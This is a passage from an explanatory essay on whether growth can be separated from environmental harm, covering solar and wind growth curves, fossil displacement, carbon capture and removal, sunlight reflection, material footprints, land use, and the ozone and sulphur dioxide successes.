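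The curves separate later. At a share of 8.7%, which solar reached in 2025, the first technology's growth would have slowed to about 17% and the second's to 26%. Solar's share of world electricity grew by about 26%, which is evidence against a low ceiling, although the match with the second curve is a coincidence because the curves use round numbers. However, factories shipped hardly more panels in 2025 than in 2024, which may be a sign of a low ceiling. Yearly shipments level off when a technology reaches the steep middle of its curve, but they also level off for a while when a glut ends or grid connections run short.

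In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power compared to the growth required for global climate targets* (2021), Aleh Cherp, Jessica Jewell and colleagues fitted S-curves to the historical growth of wind and solar power in the 60 largest electricity systems. They identified the countries where growth had already stopped accelerating and calculated each one's fastest yearly growth as a percentage of its total electricity supply. They then compared these peaks with the global growth needed to meet climate targets in climate models.

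| Yearly growth, as a share of total electricity | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Typical national peak (Cherp and colleagues) | 0.6% | 0.8% (onshore) |
| Middle half of countries | 0.4–0.9% | 0.6–1.1% (onshore) |
| Half of the 1.5°C scenarios exceed, worldwide | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| World growth in 2025 | 1.9–2.0% | 0.6% |

In 2021, the outlook was poor. Half of the scenarios needed the whole world to add solar power at more than twice the peak pace of a typical country. Countries that started later moved through the early stages faster but did not reach higher peak rates, so there was little reason to expect the world to add solar faster than the early adopters had.

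World solar output grew in 2025 at about three times the typical national peak rate. That was faster than half of the scenarios required, though a quarter of them called for over 3.3% a year. In Pakistan, a latecomer, solar's share of electricity rose from 3% to 22% in four years, or nearly five points a year, according to IntelliNews' *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025*. Wind fits the pessimistic reading much better. Its growth in 2025 was about half of what the middle scenario needs, and wind matters most in cloudy countries where solar is weak in winter.

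The solar estimates went wrong partly because a temporary slowdown caused by policy can look like a lasting limit on growth. German solar construction collapsed after the government cut subsidies in the early 2010s, and a curve fitted a few years later would have suggested that the market had matured. Germany now builds about twice as much solar capacity each year as it did during that first boom.

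Official projections for the whole world were wrong in a similar way. In 2009 the IEA's main scenario had solar capacity reaching 244 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. The world passed that in 2016, and by the end of 2025 it had almost ten times as much. In edition after edition, the IEA showed yearly installations staying near their latest level, but they kept rising. The agency replies that these scenarios show what existing policies would produce, not forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of any one edition, but policymakers and investors used the scenarios as forecasts. A long run of errors in one direction is a reason to distrust the next cautious scenario, though it does not guarantee that solar will beat that one too. Governments have promised to triple renewable capacity between 2022 and 2030, and the Energy Transitions Commission expects them to fall about 900 GW short.

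### Does new energy replace the old or add to it?

Some scholars doubt that clean energy displaces fossil fuels at all. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* (2024) that there has never been an energy transition, only additions of new energy sources to old ones. Coal did not end the use of wood, because mines needed huge amounts of timber to prop up their tunnels. Oil did not end the use of coal, because cars, pipelines and tankers need steel, and steelmakers burn coal. On this view, solar panels, which are made in Chinese factories that run largely on coal, are another addition.

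In *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012), the sociologist Richard York used data for most of the world's countries over fifty years to estimate how far non-fossil energy replaces fossil fuels. After allowing for income and other influences, he estimated that each extra unit of non-fossil energy displaced less than a quarter of a unit of fossil energy. For electricity, each extra unit from non-fossil sources displaced less than a tenth of a unit generated from fossil fuels.

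York's result fairly describes the twentieth century, but it may not hold for wind and solar. Nearly all the non-fossil energy in the data came from dams and nuclear reactors, which governments often built alongside coal plants because they expected demand to grow rapidly. In a statistical analysis, that joint growth could easily look like a failure of non-fossil energy to displace fossil fuels. Wind and solar farms have no fuel costs, so grid operators take their power first and turn down whichever plant is most expensive to run. Hausfather cites a 2024 study by Brantley Liddle, who found that wind and solar cut coal and oil generation roughly one for one.

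World electricity demand rose by 13,600 TWh between 2005 and 2025, and fossil fuels met 45% of the increase. They met 29% of the increase from 2015 onwards and none of it in 2025. Clean sources begin to replace fossil fuels once their output rises by more than demand does. This has happened in some places and only appears to have happened in others.

The European Union crossed it years ago, and in 2025 wind and solar supplied 30% of its electricity, more than fossil fuels for the first time. IntelliNews reports an Ember estimate that wind and solar built since Russia's invasion of Ukraine have saved the EU €121 billion in fossil fuel imports. Europe was an easier case because its electricity demand has hardly grown.

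China is the harder and more important test. Its solar output rose by 43% in 2025, its wind output by 14% and its nuclear output by 8%, and coal generation fell by 1.9% even though demand kept growing, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’*. Total coal use did not fall, because power stations, steelworks and cement kilns used less but chemical plants burned or processed more. Fressoz could fairly point to this new demand for coal. Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that China's fossil CO2 has been roughly level since a peak in March 2024. It fell by 1% in the second quarter of 2026, but only because a sharp drop in oil use outweighed a rise in coal use.

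India's fossil generation fell by 52 TWh in 2025, almost as much as China's 56 TWh, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Renewable energy sets global record* (2026). Most of India's drop was due to an early and heavy monsoon, which filled reservoirs and kept people cool, and the country's emissions are rising again in 2026. In Pakistan, households, farmers and factories bought cheap Chinese solar panels largely on their own initiative, and the government has cancelled shipments of liquefied gas that it no longer needs, even though energy demand did not suddenly drop.

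Chinese factories burn a lot of coal to make solar panels, but within a year or two a panel typically generates as much energy as was used to make it, and it lasts for more than 25 years. In *China's clean-tech exports in 2026 to avoid as much CO2*, Myllyvirta (2026) calculates that the clean technology China exports in 2026 alone will avoid as much CO2 as Brazil emits in a year.

So York and Fressoz are right about the past, and about world energy as a whole up to 2025, when every fuel set a record. But their rule is breaking down in electricity.

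### New demand and rebound

Evans and Nam report that data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, around 2% of the world's electricity. Their use rose by 130 TWh, which was about 15% of the growth in global electricity use and equal to roughly a fifth of the growth in solar generation. Their share of growth was much larger in some places, such as the US, where they made up half of the increase in electricity use. American coal use rose by 10% that year, partly because demand was strong and partly because gas was expensive.

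According to LSE's *Has the clean energy transition stalled*, coal and gas supply about 56% of the energy data centres use, and renewables are expected to meet between half and two-thirds of the coming growth in their energy use. If so, data centres will slow the decline of fossil power but won't be the main influence on it.

Cooling will probably matter more. Evans notes that it will drive over 40% of the growth in the world's useful energy demand up to 2035. University of Sussex's *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains* describes research which found that clean electricity grew faster than demand in the first three quarters of 2025, but the researchers fear that this is already reversing. The margin was 38 TWh, which one hot summer in India could erase. People do need most of their cooling when the sun is shining, which makes it easier to supply with solar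 power. Electric cars and heat pumps also raise electricity demand, but this growth is welcome because they replace more energy from fuel than they use in electricity.

Rebound is a different problem, in which people use a device more because greater efficiency makes it cheaper to run. Suppose a new car burns 30% less petrol per kilometre and its owner drives 10% further as a result. Fuel use falls by only 23% (0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77), so about a quarter of the expected saving is lost. The owner may also spend the money saved on a flight, which burns more fuel. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021), Paul Brockway, Steve Sorrell and colleagues reviewed studies of all such effects together and concluded that they may cancel more than half of the expected savings. The size of the rebound is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much energy the economy would have used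 without the efficiency gain.

If rebound is that large, efficiency will contribute less than many climate models assume, and clean supply will have to contribute more. Rebound does much less damage to the climate once the energy is clean. A Pakistani farmer whose solar pump costs nothing to run may pump far more water, which is bad for the aquifer but adds no CO2. Oil use can also rebound as drivers switch to electric cars. Each switch makes oil slightly cheaper for everyone else, and some of them will burn more unless governments tax oil or limit its production.

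### What policy has done

Nearly all the early buyers of wind and solar power had help from governments, so the spread of these technologies doesn't show that markets would have adopted them without it. It is harder to say which policies work. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Annika Stechemesser, Nicolas Koch and colleagues examined 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. For each country and sector, they used a statistical method to look for sudden drops in emissions that incomes, population and trends elsewhere could not explain, then checked which policies had come into force around that time.

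Researchers found 63 large drops in emissions, which together cut CO2 by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. Most followed a combination of policies. Bans on coal plants or petrol cars did not produce large cuts by themselves, but they did when combined with taxes or price incentives, as with coal power in Britain and cars in Norway.

The count of 63 successes among 1,500 policies is poor, but it partly reflects the method, which can detect only big, sudden changes. It would miss a subsidy that lowers emissions by 1% a year for fifteen years, and it would miss the effect of German solar subsidies that made panels cheaper for Pakistan. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) pooled 80 evaluations of carbon prices and found that the schemes had cut emissions by 5 to 21%, or 4 to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. These cuts are worthwhile, but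 they are one-time reductions over several years, and the UN's paths require cuts of that size every two or three years.

Dugoua and Moscona (2025) stress that the right policy depends on how mature the technology is. A new technology needs research money and guaranteed buyers. Solar power now needs cheap finance, permits and grid connections more than subsidies.

Policy can also slow the switch to clean technology. When the US government ended its tax credit for electric cars at the end of September 2025, their share of new car sales fell from about 10% in the third quarter to under 6% in the fourth. Buyers had rushed to beat the deadline, so the drop exaggerates the lasting effect. By contrast, Norway taxes petrol cars heavily, and almost all new cars sold there are electric.

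### Grids, permits and plants that already exist

A developer can build a solar farm in a year or two, but new power lines often take between five and fifteen. In 2023 the IEA counted at least 3,000 GW of renewable projects waiting for a grid connection, half of them at an advanced stage. Some would never have been built, because developers often file several applications for one project. Even so, the queue was several times the renewable capacity the world builds in a year.

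China is building wind and solar faster than its grid can absorb their output. In early 2026, grid limits forced operators to waste nearly 10% of the country's wind and solar output, according to the Energy Transitions Commission, and China's emissions rose by 2% in the first quarter as a result. Batteries can solve part of the problem. China added 75 GW of storage in 2025 while its peak demand rose by 55 GW, so in principle it could meet the extra evening demand without new coal plants. Worldwide, battery additions rose by around 40%, to almost 110 GW.

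Governments can speed up permitting faster than they can expand grids. In 2022, Germany gave wind power legal priority over most competing interests and set aside more land for it. Yearly approvals for onshore wind farms rose from about 4 GW in 2022 to about 14 GW in 2024. Turbines go up about two years after approval.

The hardest limit is the stock of machines that already burn fossil fuels. The world has well over a billion cars, and people buy about 80 million new ones a year. If every car sold from tomorrow were electric, petrol and diesel cars would still be on the road in the 2040s. Many of Asia's coal plants are less than 15 years old and could run for another 25. In 2022 the IPCC estimated that existing fossil fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2018 onwards if its owners ran it as they had in the past, or 850 billion including the plants then planned.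 Owners have since emitted part of that total and built more infrastructure. The carbon budget for 1.7°C is 510 billion tonnes.

Clean power must therefore displace existing fossil fuel plants as well as win the market for new ones. For that to happen, it has to be so cheap that owners leave working plants idle, or governments have to make them close. Solar already undercuts new coal plants almost everywhere, but the owner of an old coal plant has paid off its construction and only has to cover fuel and wages. In much of Asia, guaranteed contracts pay owners whether or not anyone needs the electricity, so coal plants keep running even where solar could replace them for much of the day.

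## What happens to the emissions that cheap clean power cannot remove?

Clean electricity can replace coal power stations, petrol cars and gas boilers, but it cannot yet make most of the world's steel, power transatlantic flights or stop cattle from producing methane. The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of energy, industry and finance leaders, estimates that electrification could remove about 60% of greenhouse gas emissions, or 36 billion tonnes a year, at little or no extra cost. About 8 billion tonnes come from heavy industry, aviation and shipping, where companies know how to cut emissions but would pay much more to do it. Another 14 billion come from farming, land use and waste, where no one has a clear technical solution.

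Emissions that are expensive to cut can become cheaper to cut over time. In 2018 the Commission still counted long-distance lorries among the hard cases, but batteries have since improved enough for sales of electric lorries to grow quickly in China. But low cost does not guarantee quick adoption. Industrial heat pumps are already competitive for low-temperature heat in 17 EU countries, yet factories have installed about 1% of what is technically possible.

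The emissions that are expensive to remove are large enough to matter for the carbon budget. If companies adopted clean technology only where it was cheaper, China's steel, cement, aluminium and chemical plants would emit 68 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2025 and 2050, according to a BloombergNEF projection that the Commission cites. That is 13% of the world's remaining carbon budget for 1.7°C.

### Steel and cement

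Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen. In a blast furnace, carbon from coal removes the oxygen and forms CO2, about two tonnes for every tonne of steel. Electric furnaces can melt scrap with clean power and already make more than a quarter of the world's steel, but there is too little scrap to make the rest.

Hydrogen can also remove the oxygen from iron ore, forming water. The process is clean only if the hydrogen is made cleanly, but producers make nearly all of today's hydrogen from gas or coal. "Green" hydrogen comes from splitting water with renewable electricity. Making a tonne of steel takes about 55 kilograms of green hydrogen. At the European price of €7 to €9 a kilogram, the hydrogen alone costs €385 to €495, not far below the usual price of a finished tonne of steel. It would cost about $165 at India's record-low bid of about $3 a kilogram, and $110 at China's 2030 target of $2.

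Even that would not be cheap enough. The IEA calculates that, without policy support, hydrogen would need a negative price for this steel to cost the same as ordinary steel. The rest of the process already costs more than making steel with coal.

If clean steel costs $300 a tonne more than ordinary steel and avoids two tonnes of CO2, a carbon price of $150 a tonne would cover the difference. The price is about $80 in the EU and $11 in China, which makes over half of the world's steel. A steelmaker competing on price cannot absorb the extra $300, but a car contains roughly a tonne of steel, so using clean steel would add less than 1% to the price of a $40,000 car. Rules that require manufacturers to buy some clean steel could therefore work where a moderate carbon price does not.

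Cement is harder because about 60% of its emissions come from the limestone (calcium carbonate) itself, which releases CO2 when cement makers roast it to get lime. A kiln that ran on clean electricity would still emit that CO2. Producers can replace some of the lime with clay or slag, but for the rest the leading option is carbon capture and storage, in which the plant separates CO2 from its exhaust and pumps it deep underground. At $150 per tonne of CO2 and 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement, capture would add $90 to the cost of a tonne of cement, which often sells for little more than $100.

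The IEA expects cement made with carbon capture and steel made with hydrogen to cost significantly more than the ordinary versions in most regions over the next decade, according to REGlobal (2026). The largest cement plant with carbon capture is Heidelberg Materials' Brevik works in Norway, according to OGN. It captures about 400,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, half of its emissions, while cement plants worldwide emit roughly 2.5 billion tonnes.

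### Planes, ships and farms

Kerosene holds about forty times as much energy per kilogram as a battery, so batteries are too heavy for long flights. Airlines can instead burn fuel made from waste fats, or from green hydrogen and captured CO2, in the engines they already have. The EU's aviation safety agency put 2024 prices at about €730 a tonne for fossil jet fuel, €2,100 for the waste-based kind and €7,700 for the synthetic kind. Fuel is between a quarter and a third of an airline's costs, so switching entirely to waste-based fuel would raise total costs by about half. Passengers would notice that increase, whereas someone buying a car made with clean steel would not notice the extra cost. These alternative fuels make up less than 0.7% of jet fuel, and they only partly reduce the warming from vapour trails.

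Ships can run on methanol or ammonia made from green hydrogen, but these fuels cost several times as much as fuel oil. In April 2025 countries approved a carbon price and fuel standard for shipping, but a coalition led by the United States then persuaded enough of them to postpone adoption for a year. The Energy Transitions Commission considers this uncertainty the main obstacle to investment in clean shipping fuel. More than a third of seaborne cargo by weight is coal, oil and gas, so some of shipping's emissions will disappear as the world burns less of them.

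Microbes produce much of farming's emissions. They make methane in the stomachs of cattle and in flooded rice fields, and they turn fertiliser into nitrous oxide. Draining rice fields for part of the season cuts their methane by a third or more. A feed additive cuts methane from dairy cows by around 30%, but the animals must eat it every day, which is impractical for grazing herds. For now, the surest way to reduce emissions from cattle is to keep fewer of them. Methane from farming and other biological sources has fallen by only 2% in three years.

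Farmers also clear forests. Permanent deforestation emits about 3.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, according to the Global Carbon Budget, and new forests absorb about half that. Stopping deforestation takes law enforcement and money, not new technology, and progress can be quick. The loss of untouched tropical forest fell by 36% in 2025, though partly because fires had made losses exceptionally high in 2024.

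### How announced projects have fared

Companies have announced hundreds of plants that would make clean versions of these products. The Energy Transitions Commission gives the count for June 2026:

| Product | Only announced | Investment decided | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 397 | 17 | 3 |
| Methanol and other chemicals | 183 | 21 | 4 |
| Aviation fuel | 170 | 24 | 22 |
| Cement | 27 | 2 | 1 |
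| Steel | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Aluminium | 11 | 5 | 54 |

About 17% of the 969 projects have at least reached an investment decision. Aluminium inflates this share, because most of its operating plants are old smelters that were already clean. Without aluminium, the share is 11%, and only 30 of 899 projects are running.

Many of these plants depend on green hydrogen. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2025) tracked 190 projects due to open in 2023. In 2021, companies planned to open 4.3 gigawatts (GW) of electrolysers in 2023. They cut the plan to 2.6 GW in 2022 and 1 GW in 2023, and opened 0.3 GW on time, 7% of the original plan. No project that lacked an investment decision in 2021 or 2022 opened on schedule. Of the 422 GW that companies had announced for 2030, 97% still had no investment decision. The paper estimates that building all of it would take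 $1.3 trillion in subsidies (range $0.8 to $2.6 trillion) if governments did not tax carbon.

The next results were no better, with companies delivering 0.5 GW, or 4%, of the 12.5 GW they had announced a year earlier, according to IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, a summary from Ueckerdt's Austrian university. But a missed deadline doesn't necessarily mean a project has failed. Of the capacity announced in 2021 for 2023, 86% was late and 14% had disappeared from the records. Total electrolyser capacity has grown by more than 50% a year for five years. It doubled in 2025 to over 4 GW, according to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026), mostly because of large plants in China.

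The same review reports that announced production of low-emissions hydrogen for 2030 fell in a year from 37 million tonnes to 27 million, and that companies have committed money to only 4.3 million. If steelmakers got all 4.3 million, they could make about 78 million tonnes of steel, around 4% of world production. Part of the decline is good news, because batteries and heat pumps are doing jobs that planners once gave to hydrogen. The IEA has repeatedly lowered the amount of hydrogen in its net-zero scenario for this reason.

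Companies never built 88% of the carbon capture capacity they planned between 1972 and 2018, according to *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage and the requirements of climate targets* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024). The paper estimates that capacity would reach 370 million tonnes of CO2 a year by 2030 if plans doubled by 2025 and the failure rate fell to 45%, that of early American nuclear plants. If plans stayed as they were and failed as often as before, capacity would reach 70 million tonnes. The median pathway to 2°C includes 300 million tonnes a year by 2030, and the median pathway to 1.5°C includes 900 million.

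Plans for carbon capture did not double. Planned and existing capacity together come to about 425 million tonnes a year, and developers have pushed much of the planned capacity back towards 2035, according to the IEA's *Policy and financing momentum sustain CCUS progress despite setbacks* (2026). Plants with a capacity of 68 million tonnes a year were operating in July 2026 and another 56 million were under construction, according to the Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026). If companies finish all of them, the total will be 124 million tonnes a year. That is more than the pessimistic estimate but less than half of what the 2°C pathway needs, and about 0.3% of fossil CO2 emissions.

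Most carbon capture today does little for steel or cement. Of the 62 million tonnes of CO₂ captured each year, about 49 million come from processing fossil fuels, and oil companies use about 45 million to push more oil out of the ground, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Between 1996 and 2024, companies stored just over 383 million tonnes underground (Imperial College London, *First complete record of global underground CO₂ storage gives hope during COP30*, 2025), about as much fossil CO₂ as the world emits in four days.

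Carbon capture plants and hydrogen plants are large and need much site-specific engineering, so they resemble nuclear reactors more than solar panels. Investment has gone where governments offer guarantees. The IEA found that about 85% of recent commercial bank lending for carbon capture went to the United Kingdom, where the state offers long contracts and covers some of the risks. In the United States, a tax credit of $85 a tonne does not cover the cost of capture at most factories and power stations, and developers have delayed or cancelled projects.

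### Taking CO2 back out of the air

Carbon capture at a factory stops CO2 from reaching the air, while carbon dioxide removal takes out CO2 that is already there. The established removal methods are planting forests, improving soils and using wood in buildings. The newer ones include biochar (charred plant matter buried in soil), burning plants for energy and storing the CO2, spreading crushed rock that reacts with CO2, and filtering CO2 directly from the air. Costs range from under $10 to over $1,000 a tonne, according to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026), a regular assessment of the field.

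People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air each year, 99.9% of it through forests and other established methods. Newer methods remove about 2 million tonnes a year, which is less than the world emits from fossil fuels in 30 minutes.

In the most ambitious scenarios that return warming to 1.5°C, carbon removal reaches 8.75 billion tonnes a year in 2050. Countries have pledged 3.6 billion. Newer removal methods would have to supply 70 million tonnes in 2030 and 3.5 billion in 2050. Removal by these methods has been growing by 40% a year, and at that pace would reach only about 11 million tonnes in 2030. If it then grew as fast as solar power did from 2004 to 2024, it would reach only around 1.1 billion tonnes a year by the mid-2040s. Microsoft has bought 82% of the credits that finance these methods, and has recently changed the pace of its purchases.

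The overshoot plan needs removal on this scale because even slight cooling requires so much. PBL's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025) cites a 2025 UNEP estimate that undoing 0.1°C of warming means removing about five years of current emissions. That is roughly 220 billion tonnes. At $100 a tonne, removing it would cost $22 trillion, about a fifth of annual world output. At 8.75 billion tonnes a year, it would take 25 years, or longer if some of the removal only balanced continuing emissions.

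Forests alone cannot remove the remaining emissions. UNEP found that even if fossil emissions and deforestation ended today, a century of planting and better forest management would lower the temperature by only 0.1°C, according to SRM360's *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on "Inevitable" Overshoot of 1.5°C*. Machines that filter CO2 from the air need roughly 2 megawatt-hours of heat and electricity per tonne, so removing a billion tonnes would take more than twice the energy the world added in wind and solar output in 2025. UNEP concluded that even optimistic growth in removal would probably reverse no more than a few tenths of a degree of warming this century.

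*The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ambitious scenarios remove 841 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2023 to 2100. That averages almost 11 billion tonnes a year, five times today's rate. If countries delay deep emissions cuts by ten years and still aim for 1.5°C, the total rises to 1,005 billion tonnes. The newer methods supply all of the increase because land for forests is limited. The delay also keeps warming above 1.5°C for 68 years instead of 55.

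### Does the promise of removal delay cuts?

In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on future removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They were worried partly because many climate models calculate the cheapest way to meet a target and discount future costs. At 5% a year, removing a tonne for $200 in 2070 counts as about $23 today, so the model selects it over a $50 cut now. Governments then adopt targets that depend on an industry that barely exists. If the industry fails to grow, the CO2 will already be in the air, and poor people who emitted little of it will suffer most. Anderson and Peters wanted governments to plan as if removal would not work at scale.

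In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson (2020) trace climate policy from the 1992 Rio summit to the years after the Paris Agreement. Governments restated their goals over this period, first as stable emissions, then as percentage cuts, carbon budgets and temperature limits. As they did, new technologies appeared that seemed to make those goals achievable later, including carbon capture and then carbon removal. McLaren and Markusson argue that each of these promises made it easier to put off cutting emissions.

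The sequence is real, but it does not prove that the promises caused the delay. Governments had other reasons to put off costly policies, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the prospect of removal. Aviation is a clearer case of substitution. Under the UN's scheme for international flights, airlines comply mainly by buying offsets, because clean fuel is scarce. Many of those offsets pay for avoided emissions elsewhere, not removal, but either way the airline keeps burning kerosene.

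Supporters of removal reply that some of it is unavoidable. Warming stops only when net CO2 emissions reach zero, so removal must balance whatever cement kilns and aircraft still emit. In a 2016 response to Anderson and Peters, Klaus Lackner and colleagues objected that calling removal a gamble would sideline options the world may need. The philosopher Michel Bourban, whose *Overshoot and recover?* (2026) is about removal taking the place of cuts, accepts that the remaining budget is so small that some removal will very likely be necessary. Slower growth would not eliminate that need. Lamb and colleagues note that scenarios with very low energy demand or degrowth could need less removal, but the published scenarios are out of date because emissions have kept rising.

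Both arguments can be right, because they concern different amounts. Balancing the last tenth of emissions would take a few billion tonnes of removal a year, and would be necessary under every policy. Removing hundreds of billions of tonnes to undo an overshoot is necessary only because the world cut emissions too slowly, and the amount grows with each year of delay. Setting separate targets for cuts and removal, as McLaren and others proposed in 2019, would prevent a country from trading one for the other. Sweden's plan for net zero by 2045 does something similar. It requires emissions at least 85% below their 1990 level, and allows removal and other supplementary measures to cover only the rest.

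### Reflecting sunlight

If cuts and removal both fall short, governments could try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In the leading proposal, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect some light back to space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and cooled the world by about 0.5°C for a year or two. The method would leave the CO2 in the air, so the oceans would keep acidifying. It could also shift rainfall and slow the recovery of the ozone layer. If a war or political dispute suddenly stopped the flights, the warming they had masked would return within a decade or two, faster than many ecosystems could adapt. No international body has agreed authority to decide whether to start, and the prospect of cheap cooling could weaken emissions cuts even more than the prospect of removal. A UNEP working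 paper in May 2026 concluded that the evidence does not support sunlight reflection as a viable climate solution, though it called for more research. Janos Pasztor, who used to run an initiative on governing such methods, told SRM360 that it could at best limit temperatures while the world decarbonises.

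## Can growth be separated from other kinds of environmental harm?

Even if the world ran entirely on clean energy, people could still clear rainforests and drain rivers. Earth scientists track nine "planetary boundaries", limits beyond which people risk destabilising the natural systems they depend on, and climate change is one of them. By their 2025 assessment, the world has crossed seven, including those for species loss, land conversion, freshwater use and fertiliser pollution. Many critics of growth would therefore not be satisfied with net zero alone. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles every 24 years, and they doubt that it can keep doing so without ever more mining, farming and building.

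### The weight of what economies use

A country's material footprint is the weight of all the raw materials extracted, anywhere in the world, to supply what the country consumes. It covers fossil fuels, metal ores, biomass (crops, wood, fish and grazed grass) and non-metallic minerals such as sand, gravel and limestone. Like consumption-based emissions, it includes what went into making imports. When Germany imports a one-tonne car, its trade statistics record one tonne, but its footprint grows by the weight of all the ore, coal and other materials extracted to make the car, which is many times more.

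World material extraction has risen from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 106 billion, according to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, a report for UNEP. Extraction grew by about 2.3% a year and the economy by about 3%, so the decoupling was only relative, and weak. UNEP notes that output per tonne of material has improved much more slowly than output per worker or per unit of energy. Roughly half of the total is now sand, gravel and other minerals, mostly for building. People in rich countries use about six times as much material, on average, as people in poor ones.

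If past trends continue, material extraction will reach 160 billion tonnes in 2060, 60% more than in 2020. The International Resource Panel thinks that sweeping policy changes could remove a third of this increase while the economy keeps growing. That would still leave about 140 billion tonnes in 2060, so even in this hopeful case, decoupling would be only relative.

Hickel and Kallis (2020), in *Is Green Growth Possible?*, made the best-known case that material extraction will keep rising with GDP. They found that extraction grew more slowly than GDP for most of the twentieth century, but about as fast after 2000. Several rich countries seemed to have cut their material use, but most of the reduction disappeared when researchers counted the materials used to produce imports.

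Two modelling studies projected that extraction would reach about 180 billion tonnes in 2050 if trends continued, and 93 to 95 billion if the whole world became much more efficient. A third, which UNEP published in 2017, allowed for the rebound effect and projected 132 billion tonnes, despite a carbon price of $573 a tonne and a tax on extraction. Hickel argued in Resilience's *The Magical Thinking of Ecomodernism* (2018) that the world was already exceeding the sustainable level by 70%, which puts that level at about 50 billion tonnes. All three studies' projections are well above it.

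Hickel and Kallis concluded that there is no evidence of global resource use falling while the economy grows. They accept that, with strong policies, some rich countries could grow while using fewer resources for a time, but not indefinitely, because efficiency has physical limits. A steel beam, for example, needs a certain amount of steel to carry its load. If the economy grows by 3% a year and extraction stays level, each dollar of output a century from now must use about a nineteenth as much material as today.

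Defenders of growth reply that the economy can grow without using more materials. One phone has replaced a camera, a radio and a shelf of maps, and people in rich countries spend much of their extra income on things like health care and software. Critics answer that nurses and programmers spend their wages on houses, cars and flights. Two large reviews from 2020, one by Helmut Haberl and colleagues and one by Tere Vadén and colleagues, support the critics' view of what has happened so far. Both found that material use has often grown more slowly than the economy (relative decoupling), but that lasting declines in material use during economic growth (absolute decoupling) are very rare or absent.

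The evidence on construction is more encouraging for green growth. *Timely deployment of best-in-class technologies to enable development and decarbonise construction* compares how much cement, steel and timber countries use at different incomes. Use of cement-based materials per person rises with income until GDP reaches around $20,000 per person, then falls. China's cement output fell by more than a fifth between 2020 and 2024 as its property boom ended, while its economy kept growing. World extraction could therefore level off as more countries finish building. However, India and most of Africa are far below the peak, and advocates of degrowth do not want to stop them building homes. Slower growth in rich countries would do little to reduce the extraction needed for those homes.

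Water use gives a similarly mixed picture. *Doubling of the global freshwater footprint of material production over two decades* (2025) estimates that making materials consumed 25 billion cubic metres of river, lake and ground water in 1995 and 51 billion in 2021, growing about as fast as the world economy. The same figures imply that total water consumption, most of it for irrigation, rose by only about a fifth.

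### Land and species

Changes in land and sea use are the largest cause of biodiversity loss, according to the 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the UN-backed scientific panel on nature. Hunting, fishing and logging come next, followed by climate change, pollution and invasive species. Farms occupy nearly half of the world's habitable land, and about four-fifths of that area feeds livestock. The International Resource Panel attributes 90% of land-related biodiversity loss to biomass, which makes up only about a quarter of the materials extracted, by weight.

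Growth contributes to land clearance because richer people eat more meat and buy more wood, coffee and palm oil. Alexandra Marques and colleagues (2019) estimated how land use affected bird species between 2000 and 2011. The damage per dollar of GDP fell, but total damage grew because population and incomes rose. Consumers in other regions caused a third of the damage in Central and South America and about a quarter of it in Africa. A rich country can therefore regrow its own forests while its imports cause clearance elsewhere.

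Yet GDP is less closely tied to land use than to material use. The world's farmland has shrunk slightly since about 2000, while its harvest of primary crops has grown by more than half. *Unpacking the growth of global agricultural greenhouse gas emissions* finds that output per hectare has risen in rich and poor regions alike, although emissions per hectare have also risen slightly. Net forest loss fell from 10.7 million hectares a year in the 1990s to about 4 million in the past decade, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

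These averages make the record look better than it is. All of the decline in farmland is in pasture, while cropland is still expanding, often into tropical forests with the most species. Even if less habitat is lost each year, the damage accumulates, as CO2 does in the air, and ending the clearing does not bring back extinct species.

### Harms that fell while output rose

Protecting the ozone layer is the clearest success. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in fridges and spray cans, were destroying the layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol, and they have since eliminated about 99% of the substances it covers. Since then, the world economy has more than doubled and people have come to own far more fridges. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040.

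Sulphur dioxide, which forms when people burn coal and oil, causes acid rain and damages lungs. American emissions have fallen by more than 90% since 1980, while the economy has tripled. In 1990 Congress capped the total that power stations could emit and let companies trade their allowances. Many power stations switched to low-sulphur coal, and others installed scrubbers, which spray limestone slurry into the exhaust and turn the sulphur into gypsum. China later cut its emissions much faster. Li and colleagues (2017) used satellite data to estimate that they fell by 75% in about a decade, even though the country burned 50% more coal. The government ordered power stations to install scrubbers and paid more for electricity from those that complied.

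In both cases a single substance did the damage, and companies could replace or trap it at a small fraction of the cost of the final product. About twenty firms made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest expected to profit from the substitutes. Regulators could monitor a few thousand large smokestacks. Governments limited the substance itself and enforced the limit, without having to limit how many fridges people bought or how much electricity they used. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch.

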